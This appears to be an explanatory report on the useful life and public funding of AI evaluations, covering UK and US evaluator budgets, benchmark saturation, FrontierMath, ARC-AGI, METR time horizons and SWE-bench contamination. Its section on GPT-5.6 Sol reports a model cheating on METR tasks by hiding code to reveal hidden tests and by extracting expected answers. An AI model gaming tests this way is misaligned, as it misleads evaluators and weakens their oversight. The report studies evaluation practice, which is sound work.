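# How long AI evaluations stay useful, and how to value them as public investment

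## What governments buy when they fund AI evaluation

An AI evaluation is a procedure that measures what an AI system can do or tends to do. It includes the tasks, the software that presents them, the grading, and the judgement about what a score means. A benchmark is narrower, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. AI companies evaluate their own products and academics publish benchmarks, but since 2023 some governments have also paid for their own evaluators. These public bodies concentrate on frontier models (the most capable models at a given date) and on abilities that affect national security, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon.

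Nobody knows how fast AI will progress, but evaluations help a government make better decisions either way. If progress is fast, they can give early warning of dangerous abilities, and if it is slow, they can provide evidence that costly precautions are unnecessary. This would make evaluation capacity a no-regret policy, one that beats doing nothing in every scenario, if tests did not have to be replaced. A test that separates strong models from weak ones this year may be too easy for every new model next year, or its questions may leak into the data on which developers train their models. The government then has to buy another test, and tests that are worth buying once may not be worth buying every year. They also become outdated soonest when progress is fast, which is when early warning matters most.

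### One agent test from start to finish

In a hypothetical but typical case, a government evaluator wants to know whether a new model could break into a mid-sized company's network without human help. The answer could change decisions such as whether to tell hospitals and banks to tighten their defences, or whether to press the developer for stronger safeguards before release. A language model by itself only produces text, so the evaluator tests it as an agent, running it in a loop with tools so that it can take many steps towards a goal.

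Security specialists first write the task, which consists of an instruction (copy the payroll file from the finance server), a starting position (one ordinary employee's password) and a definition of success. They usually add milestones, because a pass or fail result alone doesn't distinguish an agent that clears five stages out of seven from one that never gets past the login page. Those two failures call for quite different reactions. Somebody also has to carry out the attack by hand to confirm that a route to the file exists.

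The environment is the simulated computer, network or workplace in which the agent acts. For this task, engineers have to build a small fake company with servers, staff accounts, old emails and deliberately vulnerable software. It should resemble a real network closely enough for a success to be meaningful, and it should be closed so that the agent cannot get out and attack a real one. According to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing in 2026, so the cost of a test should now include containment.

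The harness is the software that connects the model to the environment. It presents tasks to the model, gives it tools and records its answers. It sends the model an instruction, runs the command the model returns on the fake network, and sends back the output. This cycle repeats, perhaps hundreds of times, until the model signals that it has finished or runs out of time or computing. A model with good tools and a way to keep notes will get further than the same model without them, so a low score can reflect a weak model or a weak harness.

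A grader then decides what the agent achieved. In the network test, the grader can be a short program that checks whether the agent has produced a secret string from the payroll file. If the agent must write a plan or an analysis, human experts or a second AI model have to mark the work against a list of criteria, and the evaluator has to check their marking too. Graders sometimes reject good answers that take an unexpected form, or accept files that an agent obtained through a flaw in the test instead of through the intended attack.

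One attempt proves little, since a model behaves differently from run to run. If the agent succeeds in 6 attempts out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for its underlying success rate stretches from about 31% to about 83%, which is too wide to be very useful. With 60 successes out of 100, the interval shrinks to roughly 50% to 69%. The evaluator has to pay for ten times as many runs to reduce the interval to a little over a third of its original width.

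Even a precise success rate is hard to interpret on its own. Whether 60% is alarming depends on how hard the task is for people, so the evaluator needs a human baseline, which means timing security professionals as they attempt the same task under the same conditions. The result is much more worrying if they need two days than if they need twenty minutes. Baselines are slow and expensive because the evaluator has to pay for the time of people with scarce skills.

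Funding an evaluation does not guarantee access to the model. Before release, the developer has to grant that access. The evaluator may also want a version with the safeguards switched off, since a model's refusal to attack a network reveals little about whether it could. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a bill to give the American evaluation centre a statutory basis, developers would enter into voluntary agreements for classified and unclassified testing. The draft text exempts the information they share from public-records requests, forbids governments to use that information to regulate them, and gives the centre's director no enforcement powers. These terms are meant to encourage developers to take part, but a developer could still decline.

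Computing is easier to buy, though the sums can be large. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, along with up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for free use of their models. The lab will use AI to detect biological threats rather than evaluate AI, so an evaluator's costs may be split differently. Still, the figures suggest that using models can cost about as much as the rest of a laboratory's budget. An evaluator that took such credits would depend on the companies whose products it tests.

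The last expense is staff, who work on every stage described above. After the runs, they read the records, work out why the agent failed where it did, try a better set of tools, and write up what the result does and does not imply for the official who asked. Private employers pay more for these skills. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made that point to Congress in July 2026 and proposed "tours of duty", in which talented people join the government for a while to do the testing.

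### Building a test and running it

Some of these costs arise once, when the test is built, and others recur with each new model. The tasks, environment, grader and human baseline are mostly building costs. Once the fake company exists and the professionals have completed their two days, the evaluator can test another model without repeating either step. Running costs include computing, arranging access, and staff time to adapt the harness and read the results. The harness is also mostly a building cost, but many tests can share one.

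Write B for the cost of building a test, r for the cost of running it on one model, and n for the number of models it measures before it stops being informative. The average cost of a useful result is then

B/n + r.

Suppose, hypothetically, that the network test costs £1 million to build and £50,000 per model to run. Each result then costs £100,000 if the test covers twenty models, but £300,000 if it covers only four. The whole difference comes from n, the number of models tested. That number depends on the test's useful life, which is the time during which the test can still change a given decision.

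The formula is too simple in one respect, since it treats a test as a stand-alone object. A government that wants an answer about every important new model has to start building the replacement before the old test fails, so for part of the time it pays for two. It also keeps the team in place between tests. Hence public funding normally takes the form of an annual budget for an institution, and the budgets below do not separate building from running. (How public accounts ought to class the two is a question of its own.)

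### The British budget

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), tests the most powerful models before their release. In October 2025, DSIT (2025) set out the institute's research budget of £66 million for 2025/26, then £240 million over the four years to 2029/30 (£60 million a year). The money is to "maintain current operations", according to a footnote.

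That funding is flat in cash terms after a 9% cut, so inflation will erode it, while the department expects its overall research budget to grow in real terms. In the same plan, the allocation for the National Measurement System, which maintains the country's standards for physical units, rises from £130 million to £145 million over the period. The planners evidently saw AI measurement as an activity of roughly constant size. The £60 million is not guaranteed, because DSIT described its figures as a guide and kept the freedom to move money between years and away from programmes that perform poorly.

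A year later, in October 2026, HM Treasury announced an additional £120 million for the institute, to fund testing of new AI systems, research and technical standards. Professional Security (2026) confirmed that the sum was in the Budget. It equals half of the institute's four-year plan, but the announcement gives no dates for it, even though it spreads £23 million for another body, the AI Economics Institute, over three years. Spread evenly over the four years of the existing plan, the new money would bring the institute's budget to £90 million a year. Spread over the last three of those years, it would bring the budget to £100 million a year, and if the institute spent it all in a single year, that year's budget would be £180 million. Until the government publishes a spending profile, the funding can safely be stated only as £60 million a year plus £120 million at unstated dates.

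The same Budget contained £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents with rogue agents. This work is related to evaluation but separate from it, so counting the money as evaluation funding would overstate what Britain spends on finding out what models can do.

### The American budget

The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is much smaller. Formerly the AI Safety Institute, it is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement science. According to FedScoop, CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the year to September 2026, and in each of the two previous years. MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal* described the 2026 figure as "up to $10 million" within $55 million for NIST's AI research, and reported an accompanying instruction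 to evaluate American and Chinese capabilities.

For fiscal 2027 the administration asked for far more. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing paper for the hearing at which Kratsios spoke, lists a $16.053 million increase, which would bring CAISI to $27 million. About $11 million of the increase would go to evaluating new American and foreign systems for their capabilities, vulnerabilities and threats to national security, and $5 million to research and published evaluations of frontier models. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), by NIST's own budget officials, has CAISI rising from $11 million to $28 million. The difference seems to come from rounding and bookkeeping. NIST's AI programme as a whole would gain $17 million, made up of the $16.053 million increase and a $0.947 million adjustment to the existing base. Adding both to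 $10 million gives exactly $27 million, so the higher total seems to count the adjustment twice.

The request also includes 34 new posts for AI work. If all of them went to CAISI, the increase would be about $470,000 per post. That is well above a federal salary, so the rest would presumably cover computing, contractors and overheads. Yet the same request would cut NIST as a whole from $1,847 million to $854 million, or by 28% excluding projects added by individual members of Congress.

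Congress has not yet decided whether CAISI gets the money. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published its Commerce Department bill only on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year. The bill's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST and no separate sum for CAISI. The House version gives NIST about $1.3 billion, including $275 million for members' own projects. Both chambers have therefore rejected the deep cut to NIST, but CAISI accounts for only one or two per cent of the agency, so these totals do not determine its funding. A stopgap law is keeping the government running until 11 December, and such laws normally hold agencies near the previous year's level. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* describes the funding levels as unsettled.

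A separate House bill on CAISI's legal footing would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. The draft would also end the centre's mandate five years after enactment and let it hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal civil service rules, at up to the Vice President's salary. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026.

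Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, offered an amendment for $100 million a year and another to lift the cap on experts, then withdrew both. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that he called $20 million insufficient for the centre's responsibilities but conceded that nobody could yet know how much it needs. At the July hearing he again put the eventual need at close to $100 million, ten times the centre's 2026 budget. He did not publish a costing, and he probably could not have produced a firm one. The draft lists the centre's duties in some detail, but their cost depends on how many models it must test each year and how long each test lasts.

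## What useful life means and how it is measured

How long a test stays useful depends on the decision it is used for, so one test can have several useful lives, some much longer than others.

Suppose that in the hypothetical network test, where an agent has to steal a payroll file, all the best models now succeed almost every time. An official who wants to know which of them is the most capable attacker will learn nothing by running the test again. Another official may want to know when a model that anyone can download will manage the same attack, because nobody can recall such a model once it is released. She can keep running the test on each new open model until one passes, which might take another year. An engineer can use the test for even longer, to check whether an update has broken something. If a model's success rate falls from 97% to 60%, the model or the harness has a fault.

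An evaluation probably stops being useful for reassurance before it stops being useful for anything else. If no agent gets past the login page, a government has some grounds for putting off expensive precautions. Those grounds weaken once scores begin to climb, long before the best models reach the maximum score. If a model succeeds every time, its score can't distinguish between being barely able to break into a mid-sized company and being able to break into almost anything.

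These differences affect the cost of a result. The network test cost £300,000 per result if it covered only four models. If the evaluator stopped using it for frontier models after those four and then ran it on sixteen open models, the average would fall to £100,000. But the sixteen extra results have value only if a pass by an open model would change what the government does, such as whether it warns hospitals and banks.

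### Saturation, stagnation and human-level performance

Most research on how long benchmarks last is about ranking the best models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to separate statistically and are near the benchmark's ceiling. The ceiling can be well below 100% if some of the answers in the key are wrong. If the scores are close together but not near the ceiling, the benchmark has only stagnated.

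The difference matters to anyone who pays for tests, because a saturated benchmark needs replacing while a stagnated one may recover. In slides on the same work, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the example of the first edition of ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles about patterns in coloured grids, where stagnation ended after a breakthrough in how developers build models. Anyone who had scrapped it while scores were flat would have lost a useful test. Flat scores can also come from faults in the test itself, as with the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, which rejects some correct solutions. A buyer therefore needs to find out why models fail before deciding what to do with a test.

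Human-level performance is a separate matter, because a benchmark can still rank models that outscore experts if their scores differ. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests models on 68 mathematical conjectures that nobody had settled by August 2026. The human score is zero by construction, so a model that solves one problem surpasses it and still has 67 left to solve. Akhtar and colleagues leave human baselines out of their definition, partly because evaluators often lack them or measure them inconsistently.

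### An index of saturation

To put a number on saturation, Akhtar and colleagues compare the gap between the best and the fifth-best model with the statistical noise in their scores. The usual standard error of a score s on n questions is √(s(1 − s)/n). They replace n with √n, so a benchmark of 10,000 questions counts as if it had 100. If s₁ is the best score and s₅ the fifth-best, the index S follows in three steps:

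SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

S equals 1 when the two models tie and falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows. The paper defines saturation as high when S is at least 0.7 and very high when S is at least 0.9.

Suppose the best model scores 0.90 and the fifth-best 0.86. The terms s(1 − s) are 0.09 and 0.1204, which add to 0.2104. With 400 questions, √n is 20, so the standard error is √(0.2104/20) = 0.103 and the gap of 0.04 is 0.39 standard errors. S is then about 0.86, which counts as high saturation. With 10,000 questions, √n is 100, so the standard error falls to 0.046 and the gap is 0.87 standard errors. S is then about 0.47, which counts as moderate saturation.

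A larger benchmark should separate the same two models better, but using √n in place of n greatly exaggerates the noise compared with the usual formula. The paper uses √n because its benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and with n the largest would almost automatically be rated unsaturated. One could also defend √n on the grounds that some noise, such as the effect of rewording a prompt, doesn't average out over more questions, but √n is not an estimate of that noise. With n, S for the 400-question benchmark drops from 0.86 to 0.05, which is low saturation. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, the first- and fifth-ranked models were 11.4 points apart, which is 1.2 standard errors with √n and almost nine with n.

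More seriously, the index leaves out half of the definition. It uses the highest score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the best model is always at the ceiling, whatever it scores. LiveBench, a benchmark with regularly updated questions, gets an S of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%, which the paper itself describes as stagnation. The problem is even clearer with FrontierMath Erdős, where GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, solved 3% of the problems (2 of 68) and the other four models solved none. The formula gives an S of about 0.78, which puts a new, almost entirely unsolved benchmark in the same category as a worn-out one.

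### The study of 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-based benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29 of them. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks under 24 months old and 54.5% among those over 60 months. They concluded that saturation increases with age, that it is lower in larger benchmarks, and that keeping the test questions private does not prevent it. The evidence is too weak to support a public funding policy of scheduling replacements by age, buying large tests, and not keeping the questions private.

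The trend with age is not statistically significant on its own, as the paper acknowledges. The difference between the youngest and oldest groups is less than 12 percentage points, and its standard error would be about 16 points if each group contained about 20 benchmarks. Age is one of the most consistent predictors in a regression that also includes test size, popularity, format and several other properties, but 60 benchmarks are not many for so many variables.

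The finding about size is partly built into the index, because the formula includes n. In the example above, S fell from 0.86 to 0.47 although the models' scores stayed the same. A larger benchmark is better at separating models with similar scores from the day it appears, which is a good reason to buy one, but this doesn't show that it goes stale more slowly.

Only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all private benchmarks that are saturated would run from about 15% to about 85%. Secrecy might therefore help a great deal or not at all, so Akhtar and Reuel go too far when their slides list the idea that it protects benchmarks as a busted myth.

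The count of 29 also depends heavily on how the index is calculated. Replacing √n with n left only 18.3% of the benchmarks in the same category, and treating every benchmark as if it had a single question left 23.3%. Comparing the top three models instead of the top five moved about half of the benchmarks to another category. Most of these moves were to a neighbouring category, and the order of the benchmarks from most to least saturated hardly changed (the rank correlations were 0.88 to 0.92). The index can therefore show with some confidence which benchmarks are more saturated than others, but not how many are saturated.

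Ideally, a funder would have a survival curve showing the share of tests still useful one, two or three years after launch. The study's age groups are only a rough substitute, because they come from a single snapshot of benchmarks that were still in use. Benchmarks taken from developers' reports had to appear in at least five such reports between January 2022 and November 2025, and all benchmarks needed a reasonably current leaderboard. Developers tend to stop reporting a test once every model passes it, so many tests that quickly fell out of use will be missing. Suppose researchers launched 100 tests in 2020, 80 saturated and fell out of use, and half of the remaining 20 are saturated today. A snapshot of the 20 would show 50% saturation, but the true figure for all 100 would be 90%.

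Popularity may bias the result in the other direction, since developers presumably try harder to do well on famous benchmarks. Today's new tests also may not age as the old ones did, because models stayed weak for several years after a 2019 test was released, whereas the designers of a 2025 test knew how capable models were and made it harder. Saturation on this index can also reverse, because one outstanding new model can widen the gap between first and fifth place and lower S.

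A proper survival curve would start with a list of all tests at launch, record when each stopped being useful for a stated decision, and allow for tests too young to have failed. The standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, multiplies the shares that survive at each age, counting only the tests that have reached that age. Suppose ten tests start and two saturate at 12 months, which leaves 80%. Two others are still in use but only 15 months old, so six tests reach 18 months, and three of those saturate then. The estimated survival at 18 months is 80% × 3/6 = 40%. A simple count of tests still in use would give 50%, because it treats the two young tests as though they had lasted 18 months.

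Akhtar and Reuel warn governments that fixed lists of benchmarks in AI governance are especially vulnerable, because officials often cannot revise them as fast as the benchmarks become outdated. This advice does not depend on the age trend. If it is already hard to tell the leading models apart, even roughly, on more than 40% of recent, widely used benchmarks, a list that takes three years to amend will usually be out of date.

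### FrontierMath

The FrontierMath benchmark is only one case, but it has a known starting date and a sequence of scores. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, launched it in November 2024 with 300 original problems because the leading models had become too good at older mathematics tests. Those models solved under 2% of the new problems. In July 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, a set of 50 more research-level problems, most of them written by professors and postdoctoral researchers. Each author did a few weeks of research and turned the result into a question whose answer a computer could check.

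The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 at its launch was about 5%, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位). GPT-5 Pro later reached 13% in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a comparison of several models with large computing budgets. By early 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 15 of the 48 private problems, or 31%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. GPT-5.4 Pro then scored 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% in June, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that no model had solved. Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated, fourteen months after launching it.

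The scores are not all on the same scale, however, because Epoch AI changed the test along the way. The change log in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* shows that in November 2025 Epoch AI raised the limit on how much text models could work with tenfold, after more and more of them had reached it. In January 2026 it dealt with a grading fault in one problem and a wording mistake in another. These repairs are small, but each of the 48 problems is worth about two percentage points.

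A much larger correction followed. In May 2026, a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After checking by hand, Epoch AI put the share at 42%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that it corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7. Of the remaining 43, 2 are public, so scores are now based on the other 41. If all 19 faulty problems had been impossible to get right, the highest possible score on the original set would have been 62%, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% would have been about three-fifths of that.

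When Epoch AI published the corrected edition, it noted that all models scored higher but their ranking was similar. Some of the jump from 38% to 88% therefore comes from corrected questions and some from a better model. Separating the two effects requires comparing a single model's scores on both editions.

The final score also needs care because it is OpenAI's own figure, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%, and OpenAI's set-up in earlier FrontierMath tests differed from Epoch AI's. If the score refers to the 41 private problems, Astra solved 40 of them. 量子位 gives Fable 5's later score as 90.2%, which would be 37 problems. The three-problem difference is only 1.4 standard errors on the usual formula, too little to say with confidence that Astra is better. When Epoch AI counts every problem as solved, it combines attempts by different models at different times.

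The rise in FrontierMath scores seems to be mostly real, even though OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the old Tier 4. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had held back, which is the opposite of what one would expect if access had helped.

Tier 4 was useful for about a year to someone who bought it to rank the best models. It may still be useful to someone who wants to know when an open model will be able to do research-level mathematics. A harder test of frontier models, FrontierMath Erdős, already exists, with a budget of $300 per problem for each model.

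Experts had expected AI to take longer to solve the problems. The mathematician Terence Tao thought the hardest of the original 300 might remain unsolved by AI for several years, and Epoch AI once wrote that some Tier 4 problems might remain unsolved for decades. When the best score on the original tiers was 50%, the team expected saturation in the next year or two, according to the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*. Fable 5 reached 87% on the corrected version of those tiers in June 2026. Funders should therefore be wary of planning around estimates of a test's life that are based on how hard its problems look to experts.

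Not every benchmark saturates this quickly. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, appeared in November 2023, when GPT-4 scored 38.8%. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) credited it with "remarkable staying power" but called it clearly saturated in May 2026, after two and a half years. METR's time horizon, a different kind of measure based on how long a task takes a person, is also saturated, according to Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*.

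### ARC-AGI

The interval between new editions of the ARC-AGI test has shrunk from more than five years to about one. The first edition dates from 2019, ARC-AGI-2 from 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 from March 2026. Models now score close to the maximum on the first edition, and in July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the series, verified a score of 97.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. These intervals are only a rough guide to useful life, since an organiser can publish a new edition while the old one is still useful, but they give an idea of how often the organisers thought they needed a new test.

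Each edition of ARC-AGI has its own tasks, and ARC-AGI-3 uses interactive environments instead of fixed puzzles, so scores on different editions are a poor measure of progress between them. Akhtar and colleagues overlook this in their study of 60 benchmarks. They cite ARC-AGI as an expert-made benchmark that is still unsaturated despite long exposure, but their single entry for it covers both the 2019 and 2025 editions, which have different tasks.

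Scores have risen faster on ARC-AGI-3 than they did on Tier 4. People can solve all of its environments, so human level is also the ceiling. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best model scored 0.5% at launch, and its *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July. On 3 September the foundation published two results for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context during a long task. OpenAI cites the higher score and says that Astra saturates the benchmark.

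Both results can be correct, because they inform different decisions. A buyer who wants to compare models from several developers needs the standard harness, on which more than a third of the scale was still unused six months after launch. A security official wants to know what a model can do with the best tools available, since an attacker would use them too, and for that purpose ARC-AGI-3 was already exhausted.

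## Why evaluations stop being informative

A test stops being informative when models become too capable for it, when its answers get into their training data (known as contamination), or when faults in its tasks or grading distort the scores. The evaluator needs harder tasks in the first case, fresh tasks of the same difficulty in the second, and repairs to the tasks or grading in the third. A funder who misdiagnoses the problem may pay for a new test when a repair would have been enough, or pay to repair a test that every new model will soon pass.

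A score alone does not show what is wrong with a test. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, and 20 of them reject correct solutions. Model A solves 72 of the 80 sound tasks and fails all the faulty ones. Model B solves 60 of the sound tasks through skill, remembers the answers to 4 more, and passes 8 of the faulty ones because it has seen the exact answers the grader expects. Both score 72%, although Model A is clearly more capable.

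Evaluators need evidence beyond the score to tell such models apart. A model that has become too capable for a test also does well on new tasks of the same kind. A contaminated model does better on old tasks than on equally hard new ones, or can recite task details that it wasn't given. Experts can find faults in a test by reading the answers and looking for correct ones marked as failures or wrong ones marked as passes.

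### METR's shortage of long tasks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, has had trouble making its tasks hard enough. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it measures progress. METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take when they succeed. It then gives the same tasks to an agent and fits a curve to show how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the length of task at which that chance is one half. If t is the time a task takes a person, h the time horizon and b the steepness of the fall, the chance of success is

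p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ).

This works well as long as the suite contains plenty of tasks shorter than h and plenty longer. Suppose an agent succeeds on 75% of eight-hour tasks and the evaluator has nothing longer. The time horizon is 24 hours if b is 1, but about 125 hours if b is 0.4. The evaluator can roughly estimate b from shorter tasks, but that estimate applies beyond eight hours only if success keeps falling at the same rate, and the evaluator can't check that without longer tasks.

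The tasks behind METR's original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, according to its February progress report (METR 2026). METR anticipated the problem and in January enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228, raising the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR 2026). But only 5 of the 228 took 16 hours or longer, and in May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

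METR runs each task six times, but the repeats add little information. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Repeated runs of five long tasks therefore give little more information than five independent observations. If an agent can do three of the five, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on such tasks runs from about 23% to 88%.

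Longer tasks can help keep an evaluation informative, but the time a task takes humans is an imperfect guide to how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming a straight-line relationship between human time and AI difficulty. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose fairly steadily elsewhere. The increase in difficulty from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much smaller than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases in time. An evaluator who commissions longer tasks should test them on current models before assuming that they are harder.

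METR updated its suite in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new version adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. One of the tasks is to design an AI evaluation, and METR's researchers found none of the models' results useful. Models still have a lot of room to improve on a task like that, but people have to grade the results, and they may disagree. METR's own account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), described capabilities as getting harder to measure.

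### GPT-5.6 Sol and cheating

A shortage of hard tasks also makes other problems worse. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic harness. METR considers it cheating to exploit bugs in the test environment or use methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol revealed the hidden tests by concealing code in its intermediate submissions. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

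METR calculated the time horizon in three ways, which differed in how they scored cheating attempts. Counting them as failures, METR's normal rule, gave an estimate of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Discarding them gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, at least 24 times the lowest estimate. If time horizons double every four months, as they had on METR's original plot, that difference equals a year and a half of progress.

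None of the three rules for scoring cheating is satisfactory. An agent that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success overstates the agent's ability to write software, though a security official might reasonably worry about an agent that is good at finding hidden files. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The choice of rule also affects how models rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that an estimate of 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos, whereas 270 hours would put it far ahead of both.

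METR can repair the bugs in the test that Sol exploited. But weaker models had probably not exploited many of these bugs, so the bugs did less damage when the suite was new. As models improve, evaluators should expect to find flaws in tests they thought were sound. METR looks for cheating with keyword searches and language models, then has several people review the suspicious runs. Any cheating they miss would count as success, so even 11.3 hours could be too high. METR also suspects that the wording of instructions affects how often models cheat, which would make some of the problem easy to fix.

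METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. METR was supposed to provide an outside check on the developer, and it ended up relying partly on the developer's figures. (OpenAI also had to approve the published report, although METR says that the review concerned confidentiality and did not change its conclusions.)

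### Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified has both faulty tests and contamination. It consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a problem and the code as it stood before the fix, and must write a change that passes tests it can't see. One weakness is that each project's programmers wrote those tests to check their particular fix.

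OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 to fix faults in an earlier benchmark, SWE-bench. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500 that looked sound. Eighteen months later, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in half a year, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tests.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3, one of its older models, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests require implementation details that the problem description doesn't mention. For example, one test imports a function by name, so a correct solution that gives the function another name fails. In another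 26, the tests check for behavior that the description doesn't cover. In one case, the original programmers fixed three bugs at once, but the description covers only one. The remaining 7 have assorted faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems that OpenAI audited, which it chose because models often failed them. The 82 faulty problems are 16% of the whole benchmark. If all 82 were impossible and the other 418 were sound, the highest achievable score would be about 84%, and a model that scored 80.9% would have solved 97% of the solvable problems. But if that model had passed all 82 faulty problems, it would have solved only 77% of the sound ones. The score alone therefore doesn't show whether the test is nearly exhausted or still has plenty of use left.

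OpenAI audited only problems that models usually fail, so the audit could find tests that are too strict but not tests that are too lenient, which would be among the problems that models usually pass.

### Evidence of contamination

OpenAI became suspicious when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One of them, from the Django project, requires a parameter called edit_only that the description doesn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that this parameter had appeared around Django 4.1, and the model then added it. The model had evidently learnt about the change from public material, which let it pass a test that an equally skilled programmer without that knowledge would probably fail.

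To see how widespread this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each problem. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the description, the correct fix and the tests. GPT-5 had 15 turns to draw out whatever the other model had memorized, and could change its approach after each reply. One judge model rated how much specific information came out, and another checked whether GPT-5 had given the answer away in its questions in the worst cases.

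All three models could reproduce parts of the fixes or descriptions for some problems. GPT-5.2-Chat wrote out a fix from a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave the exact new rule for valid usernames when the prompt identified the problem only by its ID. The quoted comment is stronger evidence of memorization than the fix, because a good programmer might guess a two-line fix from a hint but is unlikely to guess the exact wording of a comment.

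The experiment is good evidence that contamination exists, but it does not reliably show how much there is. OpenAI did not publish the share of problems that each model remembered. Nor did it report a control group, such as problems from after the models' training ended, which would have shown how often lucky guesses were counted as memories. The models may also have learned the fixes from the public code of popular projects, without ever seeing the benchmark itself. In that case, hiding the benchmark's files would not have helped.

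Comparing results on old and new problems is a better way to measure the size of the effect. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, cites an early example in which GPT-4 solved 10 out of 10 easy programming-contest problems from before 2021 and 0 out of 10 recent ones. If it had been equally good at both, a split this extreme in favor of the older problems would occur by chance only about once in 185,000 times. However, the recent problems may have been harder. A similar comparison on FrontierMath went the other way, with an OpenAI model doing worse on the problems that OpenAI had access to.

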